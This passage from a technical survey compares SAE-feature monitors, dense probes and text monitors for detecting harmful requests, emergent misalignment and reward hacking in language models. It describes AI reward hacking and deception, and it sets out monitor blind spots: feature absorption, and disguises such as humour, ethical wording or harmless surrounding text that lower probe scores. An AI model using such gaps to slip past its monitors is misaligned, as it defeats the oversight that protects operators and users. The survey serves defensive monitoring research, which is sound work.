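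Dropping layers would also save Anthropic almost no computation at run time. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe reading all 46 layers, with 4,096 numbers each, takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters takes about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. The extra layers do complicate training. Moving so many activations to storage was slower than computing them again, so the researchers recomputed them during training.

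The two papers don't show which company has the better probe, because they cover different models and different harms, and Kramár and colleagues examine only prompts. Only Anthropic's paper measures whether extra layers help, and its probe did better with all of them. An all-layer probe also makes the sweep unnecessary, since it learns how much weight to give each layer during training.

That result does not carry over directly to feature monitors. Extending a probe to every layer only adds weights, but a feature monitor needs a separate SAE for each layer, with its own indices and labels to check. Much of what one layer writes to the residual stream is still there at the next, so features from neighbouring layers will often respond to the same signal. Summing their contributions counts that signal twice, and the log shows two contributions for one concept. Watching a few well-separated layers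 seems a sensible compromise, but it would need its own test.

### Finding candidate features

The quickest way to build a watch list is to search the features' written labels for words such as "exploit" or "fraud", but a label may not describe how a feature behaves at ordinary strengths, because it usually summarises the texts on which the feature is most active. Even a readable label may not fit the case at hand, as He and colleagues found. A feature labelled "burglary" may be equally active on a news report and on a plan to break into a house. The search also misses useful features whose labels sound harmless.

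An engineer can choose features without relying on their labels by running requests known to be harmful or harmless through the model and ranking every feature by how well its strength separates the two groups, for example by AUROC. As with repeated ablation tests, some features will look good by luck. If the engineer ranks 65,536 features with varied strengths unrelated to harm on eight harmful and eight harmless requests, each feature has a 1 in 12,870 chance of being stronger on every harmful request than on any harmless one, so about five will have an AUROC of 1. Real features are mostly inactive, which changes how many get a perfect score by luck but doesn't remove the problem.

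Using more examples makes it less likely that a feature ranks highly by chance, but it doesn't help if the harmful and harmless examples are badly matched. If the harmful requests are about hacking and the harmless ones about cooking, the top-ranked features will detect computers. Rozenfeld and colleagues saw this kind of error in a classifier they trained directly on nine categories of misuse. The classifier flagged 35% of the harmless conversations they had written to resemble phishing. It used whole activations instead of single features, but ranking features on the same examples could select ones that detect the same irrelevant topics.

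Model diffing, which compares a model before and after a change, needs no labels on individual requests. The researcher runs the same prompts through both versions and looks for the features whose activity has risen most. The results include features that reflect changes unrelated to harm, such as changes of style. The method also needs a version that has started to misbehave, and it misses features that are equally active in both versions.

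### OpenAI's persona features

Earlier research had found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used model diffing to study this effect. They also produced it by training models on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 examples per field. To measure it, they asked each model 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A GPT-4o grader then judged whether the answers showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

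They searched for the responsible features as follows.

1. They ran the 44 questions through the original GPT-4o and the fine-tuned models, and used an SAE with 2.1 million features to read the middle layer.
2. They ranked the features by how much their average activity rose after fine-tuning, averaged over nine misaligned models, and kept 1,000.
3. They steered the original model with each of the 1,000 at one fixed strength.
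4. For the features that produced the most misalignment, they adjusted the strength so that no more than 10% of the answers became incoherent. They kept the ten strongest.
5. They subtracted the same directions in the misaligned models to see whether the behaviour would weaken, then read the texts on which each feature was most active.

The strongest feature was number 10, named "toxic persona". The number is its rank in step 2, not its feature index. The feature is most active in ordinary text on quotations from morally dubious characters, and also strongly active on jailbreaks that ask the model to adopt a persona. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a comically evil character. Subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment.

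Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm. Two are labeled "misc. fiction/narration" and "first person narrative", and someone searching for signs of malice would not have chosen them. Steering with the toxic persona feature made the model recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, while steering with a satire feature could produce factual errors. A monitor that watched only the toxic persona feature would therefore cover only some of what people call misalignment.

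The feature's average increase in activity over the 44 questions separated the aligned from the misaligned models without a mistake. Its activity also rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared in the answers at 25% bad examples for health advice and at 75% for code. Wang and colleagues also trained a model to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored zero for misalignment on the 44 questions, but the feature was more active, and other tests found more deception.

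Wang and colleagues had ranked the features by how much they rose in nine of the misaligned models, so a top-ranked feature was bound to do well on those nine. The feature also passed a fairer test on the models trained on subtly wrong advice, which were not used in the ranking. The 5% result is harder to interpret, because the feature may have given early warning of a problem or may have responded to a trace of bad data that would never have affected the model's behaviour.

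The larger difficulty for a runtime monitor is that the feature predicts whether a whole model is misaligned, but an alarm has to be based on a single reply. Suppose the feature's strength averages 1.0 on an aligned model's replies and 1.5 on a misaligned model's, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. A threshold of 1.25 on the average of 44 replies would misclassify about 5% of models of either kind. The same threshold applied to single replies would misclassify about 40% of them. Wang and colleagues report that one question can be enough to tell their models apart, but they measured the increase over the original model's activity on that question, a baseline that a live monitor doesn't have.

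They also describe their case as relatively easy because they knew what behaviour they were looking for, a grader could recognise it, and the fine-tuning was short and narrow. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, without the 44 questions, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100. But the steering step still needed a known behaviour to grade. Ranking features by estimated effect instead of change in activity would probably work better, since Dupre la Tour and Mossing later found more influential features that way.

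### Any, all or a weighted sum

A monitor that watches several features needs a rule for combining them. An "any" rule raises an alarm when at least one feature crosses its threshold, and an "all" rule requires all of them to cross. Suppose two features each detect 80% of harmful requests and flag 1% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. The "any" rule then detects 96% of harmful requests and flags 1.99% of harmless ones, while the "all" rule detects 64% and flags 0.01%. With ten such features, an "any" rule would flag almost 10% of harmless requests. Features for related concepts tend to be wrong on the same requests, so both rules usually change the error rates by less than these figures suggest.

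A weighted sum, like the one in the earlier worked examples, lets a strong feature make up for a weak one. One very active feature can therefore raise an alarm on its own, even if the engineer meant the monitor to detect a combination.

A yes-or-no alarm rule produces no contribution scores, so a reviewer can only learn from the log which conditions were met. If the rule requires every feature to be active, removing any one of them would have prevented the alarm. If it requires only one and two were active, removing just one of them would not have prevented the alarm, so the record should list both.

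### GAVEL's rules

Rozenfeld and colleagues built GAVEL to make such rules easy to write, share and change, much as security teams share rules for detecting network attacks. It uses 23 concepts, which they call cognitive elements. These include instructions to the user (such as to click a link or send money), behaviours (such as making threats or posing as a human) and topics (such as taxation).

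For each concept, GPT-4.1 wrote 300 short example texts. The researchers asked the monitored model to revise each text while thinking about the concept, and recorded its attention outputs as it replied. They then trained a small neural network to turn these outputs into 23 probabilities. The concepts are therefore outputs of a trained classifier, not SAE features. A GAVEL alarm lists the concepts that caused it but does not break a score down into contributions. Rozenfeld and colleagues considered SAEs too expensive to train and noted that an SAE may not contain the concept a policy needs.

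Nine rules combine the concepts. Four of them are:

| Misuse | Concepts that must be present |
|---|---|
| Phishing | Creating content, and at least one of: telling the user to click or enter something, telling the user to provide something, personal information |
| Tax scam | Making a threat, and taxation |
| Romance scam | Emotional engagement, and either building trust or posing as a human, and either a payment method or one of seven instructions to the user |
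| Election propaganda | Creating content, and electoral politics |

A concept counts as present if it has appeared anywhere in the monitored window, which in most of the experiments was the whole conversation. A threat near the beginning and a mention of tax near the end are therefore enough to trigger the tax rule. An operator can change a rule without retraining, but adding a new concept requires training.

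Rozenfeld and colleagues also define a score for "all" rules, for operators who want an adjustable threshold. The score is the geometric mean of the concepts' probabilities, so one missing concept lowers it sharply. With probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01, the geometric mean is 0.20, while the ordinary average is 0.60.

The evaluation of GAVEL used conversations of 7 to 18 exchanges that GPT-4.1 had written and GPT-5 had checked. Each misuse category had 150 harmful conversations, 50 of them reserved for choosing thresholds, and 500 harmless ones on related subjects. On Mistral-7B, GAVEL had an AUROC of at least 0.98 and a false-positive rate of at most 2% in every category. A classifier trained directly on the misuse categories had an average false-positive rate of 7%. With English training texts, GAVEL also detected 86% to 98% of harmful Spanish and Mandarin conversations in the four categories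 tested. It added 0.21 milliseconds per token to a model that took 31.8.

When the researchers padded harmful conversations with innocent chatter, GAVEL still detected more than 85% in every category. The detection rate of a GPT-4 judge that read the text fell as low as 12% on conversations that encouraged delusions. Nobody has tested GAVEL against attackers who try to cause harm without activating the concepts in its rules, a risk that Rozenfeld and colleagues acknowledge.

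GAVEL's false-positive rates are less certain than they appear in the main results. It flagged 8.8% of conversations in UltraChat, a public collection of ordinary assistant conversations, but 0.8% in a collection of everyday dialogues. The UltraChat rate may be high because an ordinary conversation can trigger any of the nine rules, so their false alarms add up. The paper also reports inconsistent rates. In its comparison of attention outputs with MLP units, the attention-based detector has false-positive rates of 14% for e-commerce scams and 9% for racism, but both rates are zero in the main results.

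Some rules are also much broader than their names suggest. Taken literally, the election rule covers a pupil's essay about how voting works. Its 2% false-positive rate depends on how many of the harmless test conversations asked the model to write something. This flaw is at least easy to spot in an explicit rule, whereas it would be hard to find in the weights of a dense probe.

### When a concept leaves its index

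A watch list with one SAE feature per concept can miss part of a concept because of feature splitting, where a larger SAE has several narrow features in place of a smaller SAE's one broad feature. Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text, in a small SAE and three in a larger one. Similarly, a feature for login credentials might split into features for passwords, session tokens and cloud access keys. An engineer who adds only the password feature to the watch list will miss the other two.

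Splitting can also prevent an alarm. Where a single feature would have had a strength of 4.0, two related features might have strengths of 2.5 and 2.0. Neither crosses a threshold of 3, although their sum would.

In the OpenAI study, at least three of the ten features on the watch list involved sarcasm, and their directions were related but distinct. Obviously wrong advice tended to activate the features for satire and for sarcasm in fiction, while subtly wrong advice tended to activate one for understatement. A watch list based only on the obvious cases could have left out the understatement feature.

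Absorption is harder to notice because the watched feature seems to work. Suppose an SAE has a general feature for credentials, with direction g, and a specific one for cloud access keys, with direction s. Both directions have length 1 and are perpendicular. When the text contains a cloud key, the activation includes g + s, since a cloud key is also a credential. The SAE can represent this in two ways:

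- It can use both features at strength 1, so that two features are active and their strengths add up to 2.
- It can change the specific feature's direction to (g + s)/√2 and use that feature alone at strength √2, about 1.41.

A sparse autoencoder can represent a cloud key with two active features, a general one for credentials and a specific one for cloud keys, or with the specific feature alone. Both options reproduce the activation exactly, but training rewards sparsity and so favours the single feature. The specific feature absorbs the general one, and the encoder learns to keep the general feature off whenever it detects a cloud key. A monitor on the credentials feature then reads zero on cloud keys, even though the feature's label is accurate for every other kind of credential.

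An overall detection rate can hide a subtype of harmful request that the monitor misses. If a test set has 100 harmful requests and the monitor misses all 10 that involve cloud keys but catches the rest, its overall detection rate is still 90%. Engineers should test a watch list separately on each important subtype. They can also add features whose directions have a high dot product with that of a watched feature, but this causes more false alarms.

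The information is still in the activation. In this example, the dot product of g with the activation is 1 whether or not absorption has happened, so a dense probe along g would still detect the cloud key. A monitor can check for absorption by recording the activation's dot product with each watched direction next to the feature's strength. A high dot product with zero strength suggests absorption, though other features with overlapping directions can produce the same pattern. The check doubles the small amount of computation needed for the watched features' strengths.

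## Experiments on labelled data: features, dense probes and text monitors compared

A dense probe can detect a cloud key that a credentials feature misses. Researchers run both kinds of monitor on the same labelled examples to measure how much such misses reduce overall accuracy. Some also test a monitor that uses only the text, because internal signals are worth using only if they are more accurate or need less compute.

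Several of these studies report F1, a single number that falls with both missed cases and false alarms:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of correct alarms, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of missed cases. The earlier example of 10,000 requests had 80 correct alarms, 99 false ones and 20 misses, so its F1 is 160/279, or 0.57. With 100 harmless requests in the test instead of 9,900, the same monitor would raise about one false alarm and its F1 would be 0.88. F1 scores from tests with different proportions of harmless requests are therefore not comparable.

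### SAE features as detectors of reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score on a task without doing it as intended, for example by filling an answer with keywords that a grader looks for. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, built a monitor from SAE features to detect it. They fine-tuned two versions of each of three small open models (Falcon3-7B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B), one on ordinary instructions and the other on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of examples of reward hacking. They built the monitor in four steps.

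1. They trained an SAE with 8,000 features on each of the model's last four layers, using activations from both versions.
2. They put the feature strengths on a common scale and compressed them with principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces many numbers with fewer weighted combinations of them.
3. For each layer, they trained a logistic classifier to estimate the probability that a token's activation came from the hacking version.
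4. They averaged these probabilities over the answer and over the four layers, and flagged the answer if the result was at least 0.5.

They then tested the monitor on new versions of each model, fine-tuned on mixtures with 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% hacking examples. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was a hack, and they used F1 to score the monitor against those judgments. F1 ranged from 0.76 to 0.95 for these new versions. For the fully hacking versions, it was 0.96 for Llama and 0.90 for Falcon but only 0.78 for Qwen, although the monitor had been trained on activations from those versions.

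The classifiers learned to recognise which version of the model was writing, not whether a particular answer was a hack. Both versions answered the same prompts, so the classifiers can't have told them apart by topic, but they could have used differences in style. The F1 scores don't rule this out. If GPT-4o labelled 82% of a version's answers as hacks, a monitor that flagged every answer would have an F1 of 0.90, the same as the Falcon result, but Wilhelm and colleagues don't report that percentage. They also didn't train a dense probe on the same activations, so we can't tell whether the SAEs helped.

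Nor do they list the features behind a score, but a reviewer could recover them. Scaling and PCA are both linear, so the classifier's log-odds for a token are still a weighted sum of feature strengths. If σ_i is the standard deviation of feature i, P is the PCA matrix and w holds the classifier's weights, the feature's contribution is

c_i = (Pᵀw)_i f_i / σ_i

and the feature averages that the scaling subtracts go into the constant. This sum is exact for one token at one layer. It breaks down for the whole answer, because the monitor converts log-odds to probabilities before averaging them. Removing a contribution of 2 lowers a token's probability from 0.98 to 0.88 if its log-odds were 4, but from 0.73 to 0.27 if they were 1.

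The monitor calculates a probability for every token, then averages them to make a single decision. Raising the alarm earlier would probably require a different rule for each model, because when the models wrote out their reasoning first, Llama's probabilities started high and declined, while Qwen's rose towards the end. Compared with direct answers, written reasoning raised the average probability for Llama and Falcon versions trained on 5% or 10% hacking examples, but the average for the harmless versions stayed low. An operator who has set a threshold on direct answers should therefore check it again on written reasoning.

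### Features and whole activations in GPT-4o

Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, provide the missing comparison with dense probes. Working at OpenAI with a version of GPT-4o, they tried to detect harassment and violence in 2,610 passages that experts had labelled, wrong answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews. They compared four methods:

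- **Prompting.** The model answers a question such as whether the passage contains violence, and the score is the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No".
- **Dense probe.** A logistic classifier uses the activation at the passage's last token.
- **Prompted probe.** The researchers add the question after the passage and train a dense probe on the activation at the very end.
- **SAE probe.** For each feature, the monitor takes the highest strength anywhere in the passage. It keeps the 1,000 features whose averages differ most between the two classes, out of about 512,000, and applies a logistic classifier to them.

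The prompted probe usually did best when there were few training examples. With many examples, the SAE probe roughly matched it, and all three trained methods could beat plain prompting, by a wide margin on the factual questions. The SAE probe also beat the ordinary dense probe in most comparisons. For harassment, ten features were enough for competitive accuracy when training data was plentiful. A reviewer could check ten contributions, but checking 1,000 would hardly be practical.

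The prompted probe takes more compute than it appears to, because the model has to process the passage a second time with the question attached. Tillman and Mossing also warn that a model disposed to protect its own harmful outputs could treat the monitoring question as a cue to hide the evidence. Probes that add no prompt don't provide this cue.

The advantage of features was less dependable on new kinds of data. For both harassment and violence, Tillman and Mossing trained probes on English passages and tested them on other languages. They also trained probes on single messages and tested them on conversations. In both language tests, SAE probes did worse on the new data than dense probes with the same accuracy on familiar data. All the methods behaved more alike when the format changed.

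The test sets for harassment and violence were also small, with 522 passages each. At an AUROC of 0.9, the standard error for harassment is about 0.02, so small differences on that test set mean little. The researchers add that, in an informal comparison, a much smaller model fine-tuned for moderation on a larger dataset matched or slightly beat their best methods on those two tasks.

Part of the SAE probe's lead may come from taking the maximum over the whole passage, while the dense probe used only the last token. Taking the maximum of raw activations made the dense probe worse, but a dense probe can combine tokens in better ways.

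### Stronger baselines remove most of the advantage

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes with dense probes, using activations from Gemma-2-9B. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. On tasks where both kinds of probe used only the last token, SAE probes beat the dense methods 2.2% of the time. Taking each feature's maximum over all tokens raised this to 19.6%. When the researchers added an attention probe, which learns how much weight to put on each token, to the dense methods, the SAE probes' win rate fell to 8.7%. These rates match one, nine and four wins out of 46 tasks, although the paper describes a sample of 60. With either sample size, the changes in win rate come from only a few tasks.

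Their main comparison measures what an engineer would gain by having SAE probes available. For each task, they picked the method with the best AUROC on validation data and measured it on test data, first without SAE probes among the options and then with them. Selecting on validation data avoids crediting SAEs for lucky results on the test set. With up to 1,024 training examples, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered average test performance.

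Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes brought no meaningful average improvement when training data was scarce, imbalanced or mislabelled. They tested these conditions because features might help there, since a classifier restricted to a few meaningful concepts has less room to learn accidental patterns in the training set. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and flipped up to half of the labels. In eight tests where the prompts changed between training and testing, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression on whole activations. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes these results as "substantially more negative" than the ones the researchers had posted a few months earlier.

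Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion on a task closer to safety monitoring, detecting harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025, *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks*). Some training prompts wrapped a harmful request in a jailbreak. Others made a harmful-looking request innocent, for example by asking only how many words it contained. The test on unfamiliar data used other source datasets, two new jailbreaks and two new ways of making harmful-looking requests innocent.

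Dense probes were nearly perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. The best single feature couldn't fit the training data. About 20 features could, and they also worked on new prompts of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar set. The SAE had been trained on general text, so the team fine-tuned it on chat conversations, which closed only about half the gap. A dense probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation also did significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts, which suggests that the reconstruction error contained useful information about harmful intent.

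In comments on the DeepMind post, interpretability researcher Sam Marks disputed what this result implies about SAEs, arguing that even a perfect SAE might not help a sparse probe generalise. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, not whether SAEs find the right concepts. He would prefer a test in which someone chooses which features the classifier may use, based on their understanding of those features. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that a small gap would have been acceptable, but that such a large one implied the SAE had failed to find the right concepts.

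The lost accuracy matters to a company choosing a monitor, whoever is right about the cause. Marks's proposal is still relevant to watch lists, since an engineer who selects features by hand is doing what he describes. Kantamneni and colleagues tried a version of it on three tasks where the prompts had changed. They had o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, rank eight features by relevance, then dropped the ones it ranked lowest. This raised AUROC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, while the third task needed all eight features. The gains were much smaller than the losses from the change in prompts. On one of the tasks, the problem was the feature itself, which responded to "living room" in English but not in French.

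### What features reveal about the data

Both groups found features useful for checking datasets. Smith and colleagues used them to discover that their harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether a prompt ended in a bracket, and corrected this before the main comparison. They point out that the dense probes benefited from the correction.

Kantamneni and colleagues found something similar in a dataset of human and ChatGPT writing. One feature separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82, but it responded mostly to punctuation. The ChatGPT texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. The researchers also found this pattern with the dense probe, by running it over 2.8 million tokens of other text and looking at where it scored highest. The SAE's practical advantage was that its features were already labelled.

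The features' automatic labels still need checking. The best single feature for recognising places in Italy had an AUROC of 0.989, but it was labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors", so a search of the labels for "Italy" would have missed it.

One experiment favoured features when some training labels were wrong. It used CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Three language models voted on 1,000 of its examples, and the majority disagreed with the official label on 25%. Kantamneni and colleagues trained several classifiers on the official labels and scored them against the majority vote. Overall, one feature that responds to ungrammatical text was about as accurate as logistic regression on whole activations. It was considerably more accurate on the disputed sentences, perhaps because a single feature cannot fit labelling mistakes. If overall accuracy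 was about equal, the feature must have been somewhat less accurate on the undisputed sentences.

### Personal data at Rakuten

Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) contains the strongest result in favour of SAE probes. The figures come from a company that sells interpretability tools, although staff at the Japanese technology company Rakuten co-wrote the paper. The monitors had to find names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in English and Japanese messages to Rakuten's AI agent. For privacy reasons, they were trained on synthetic messages but had to work on real ones.

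The team ran each message through a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B and took the activations after layer 12. An SAE with 32,768 features converted them into feature strengths, and a classifier decided whether each token belonged to a piece of personal data. On real messages, the SAE probe found more of the personal data than any dense probe, including attention probes the team had tuned extensively. Its performance also fell less between synthetic and real messages.

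DeBERTa, a much smaller language model that the team had fine-tuned for the task, matched the SAE probe when a detection had to mark exactly the right tokens, and did better when covering half of them was enough. Goodfire also reports an F1 of 96% for the SAE probe against 51% for prompting the same Llama model to find personal data. This compares a trained classifier with an untrained one, so much of the difference may come from training. According to Goodfire, the SAE probe cost between a tenth and a five-hundredth as much as prompting larger models with comparable accuracy, but dense probes on the same Llama model would save just as much.

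Several conditions differ from the studies that went against SAEs:

- **Unit of prediction.** The Rakuten monitor classifies single tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues and Smith and colleagues classified whole prompts.
- **Change in data.** Moving from synthetic to real messages altered their length, format and mix of personal data, possibly more than the earlier tests did.
- **Size of the SAE.** Goodfire's SAE had eight features for each number in the activation, where earlier work mostly used 32. Goodfire suspects that larger SAEs split concepts more finely, which would hurt when training data is limited.
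- **Language.** Much of the data was in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 does not officially support. On English alone, the SAE probe didn't outperform the dense probe, although that comparison used a different SAE.
- **Classifier.** The SAE probe used a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and the main dense probe used another tree method called XGBoost. The earlier studies relied mainly on linear classifiers.

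Tillman and Mossing found that SAE probes trained only on English had trouble with other languages, so language alone doesn't explain the disagreement. Goodfire, however, trained on both languages. The choice of classifier could also matter. Decision trees usually split the data on one input at a time, which suits features but not raw activations, whose individual numbers mean little. This handicap can't be the whole explanation, because Goodfire also tried logistic regression on the activations and found that XGBoost worked better.

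The random forest has no weights from which to calculate contribution scores, so a reviewer would need a separate method to divide its score among features. Goodfire calls the features its probe uses "very interpretable" but leaves the evidence for future work. The Llama copy reads the messages but does not write the agent's replies, so its activations can show that a message contains a phone number but not what the agent is about to do with it.

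### Detecting high-stakes requests

Beyond the Rakuten result, most of the evidence on how internal signals compare with text monitors comes from dense probes. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a model's actions could cause serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. The probes read the 31st of Llama-3.3-70B's 80 layers and were trained on conversations that GPT-4o had written. The test data came from six other datasets, most of them based on real text, including medical notes and mental-health posts. GPT-4o also labelled the test conversations, so the results partly measure agreement with its labels, though manual checks on samples largely supported them.

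The best probe had an average AUROC above 0.91, comparable to that of language models with about 8 to 12 billion parameters, prompted or fine-tuned for the task. The probe needed about a millionth of the computation because Llama had already produced the activations. But AUROC is an average that includes thresholds no operator would use. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the probe detected 43% of the high-stakes cases and the best language model detected 55%. The researchers conclude that neither should be used alone where a false alarm directly affects a user.

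They recommend using the probe as a first filter instead. The probe scores every case, and the cases where it is least certain, those closest to its median score, also go to a language model. The two scores are then averaged. When a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B checked only the least certain 40% of cases, the combination did as well as the Llama model did alone on every case.

McKenzie and colleagues also wrote about 100 difficult prompts by hand and found four ways in which the probe went wrong:

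- **Alarming words.** Someone asked whether it was wrong to fetch a food delivery through the emergency exit. The probe classified this as high-stakes until the researchers removed the word "emergency".
- **Humour.** Joking language sometimes lowered the score of a dangerous request.
- **Ethical language.** Prompts that advocated "responsible money laundering" could escape detection.
- **Harmless surroundings.** The score fell when a request for ways to harass people followed a request for a three-day itinerary in Barcelona.

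These are chosen examples, so they don't show how often the probe fails, but they do expose a gap in the filter. If a disguise lowers a dangerous request's probe score far below the median, the filter will treat the score as confident and never send the request to the language model.

The attention probe's arithmetic shows how harmless words can hide a dangerous one. The probe has two learned vectors. For each token's activation x_t, v·x_t measures how high-stakes the token looks, and q·x_t determines its weight α_t:

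score = Σ α_t (v·x_t), where α_t = exp(q·x_t) / Σ_s exp(q·x_s)

One of the researchers' examples combined the word "jammer" with "research" and "purposes". Suppose these three tokens have v·x_t values of 5, −2 and −2, and q·x_t values of 0, 2 and 2. Their weights are then 0.06, 0.47 and 0.47, and the score is about −1.6. The probe gives "jammer" a high value but almost no weight. A reviewer could see this in a log of the three products of weight and value, so even a dense probe's score can be broken down by token, although the breakdown cannot show which concept each token activated.

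Adding 32 labelled examples from the realistic test settings improved the probes considerably, and with more examples they overtook Llama-3.3-70B, the strongest prompted text monitor. McKenzie and colleagues didn't give the fine-tuned language models the same extra data. Tillman and Mossing's probes had beaten prompting without examples from the test settings. McKenzie and colleagues attribute the difference in results to their own more carefully optimised prompts and to the larger gap between their training and test data.

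### Predicting an unsafe answer from the reasoning

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. This gives a text monitor more to read, but it can also mislead the monitor, because a model may write that a request is illegal and then comply anyway. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, tested whether activations predict the safety of the final answer better than the written reasoning does. They gave harmful requests to open reasoning models, and automated graders judged whether each answer was safe. The dense probe used the last layer's activation at the end of a sentence, compressed to 50 numbers with PCA.

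On s1.1-7B, a small reasoning model, the probe scored an F1 of 0.69 on StrongREJECT, a collection of harmful requests. The best text monitor in that comparison, a prompted GPT-4.1-nano, scored 0.52. On two other collections, the probe led by 0.71 to 0.52 and by 0.74 to 0.65. Larger text monitors, including GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, also scored lower than the probe. These scores treat safe answers as the positive class, so they measure how well a monitor finds refusals rather than harmful answers.

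The probe's lead was less clear on two other models. Chan and colleagues also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance over all thresholds. On DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the best text classifier scored 0.61 and the probe 0.54, although the probe had the higher F1. On R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the two were practically equal. Some of the probe's advantage in F1 may therefore depend on where each threshold was set.

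Seven graduate students in computer science attempted the same task on 60 examples and did worse than a probe trained on 100 examples. The students who had studied those 100 examples did worse than the ones who hadn't. Judging from interviews, they seem to have relied on irrelevant clues such as the length of the reasoning.

The probe also gave early warning. On versions of the 7B model, its F1 rose steadily from about 0.50 before any reasoning to between 0.75 and 0.80 at the end. After 30 to 40 sentences, it could predict the answer that would follow 50 sentences later with an F1 of 0.50 to 0.60. Chan and colleagues infer that the outcome may be largely settled early. But the probe was already informative before the reasoning began, so it may partly be detecting the kinds of request the model tends to refuse.

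Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) studies larger models and reports reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts when three leading open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, worked on common tests for agents. Its examples include reasoning about hidden tests and copying a remembered solution, so the category is broader than outright sabotage of a grader.

To find an internal signal, the researchers took the average activation on simple synthetic code examples with hacking and subtracted the average on examples without it. This gives a single direction in activation space, so a monitor that uses it is a dense probe. The text that activates the direction most strongly includes a passage about computers designed to do well in speed tests, which suggests that the direction represents a general concept of gaming a measure. Such passages do not prove that the model uses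 the direction when it cheats.

Goodfire says that its probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch hacks that language models miss when reading the chain of thought. These are again a seller's claims, and hacking is so common in the test that it is easy to score well on some metrics. If 96% of attempts are hacks, a monitor that flags everything has an F1 of 0.98. The false-positive rate on honest attempts would be much more informative.

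### What interpretability costs in accuracy

The studies on SAE features show what a monitor gains or loses by using a readable list of concepts, and the studies on dense probes show how monitoring internal signals compares with monitoring text.

| Study | Monitor | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilhelm and colleagues | SAE features, three models of 7–8 billion parameters | GPT-4o's labels | F1 of 0.76 to 0.96 on versions trained to hack; no dense probe for comparison |
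| Tillman and Mossing | SAE features, GPT-4o | Dense probe on the last token | Usually better on familiar data; worse in two of four tests on new data |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | SAE features, Gemma-2-9B | Several dense methods | Better on 8.7% of tasks when both sides could combine tokens |
| Smith and colleagues | About 20 SAE features, Gemma 2 9B | Dense probe | Distinctly worse on unfamiliar prompts |
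| Goodfire, with Rakuten | SAE features, Llama 3.1 8B | Dense probes and fine-tuned DeBERTa | Better than the dense probes on real data; equal to or worse than DeBERTa (seller's figures) |
| McKenzie and colleagues | Dense probe, Llama-3.3-70B | Prompted and fine-tuned language models | 43% detected at 1% false positives, against 55% for the best language model |
| Chan and colleagues | Dense probe on reasoning, models of 7–32 billion parameters | Text monitors and people | F1 of 0.69 against 0.52 in the main test; mixed results on two models |
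| Goodfire, on reward hacking | Dense probe, large open models | Language models that read the reasoning | Said to catch hacks that the text monitors miss (seller's claim) |

Features are usually somewhat less accurate than a well-designed dense probe, and the gap tends to be larger on unfamiliar data. The Rakuten study is the main exception, and nobody has yet isolated which of its conditions caused the different result. The results of comparisons with text monitors depend heavily on how much effort went into the prompts and training. Most of these comparisons also used language models from 2025 or earlier, so they may overstate the probes' relative performance.

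An operator can get an explanation without accepting the loss in accuracy by using a linear dense probe to raise the alarm and an SAE to split the probe's score by feature. The result from Smith and colleagues suggests a limit to this approach. If the reconstruction error carries much of the signal on unfamiliar prompts, the features will explain least about alarms on those prompts, which are the ones operators most need to understand.

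The explanation would add little computation because only flagged requests need it. In the earlier example, 179 of 10,000 requests raised an alarm. Running these through the model again to recover their activations would add about 1.8% to the total computation, and running the full SAE encoder on them would add about another 0.05%.

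## How thresholds are set and what they guarantee

The number of alarms a monitor raises depends on its threshold, and more alarms take more work to review and explain. An operator can choose the threshold to fit a false-alarm budget, which is the largest share of harmless alarm units that the monitor may flag.

### What a 1% budget means

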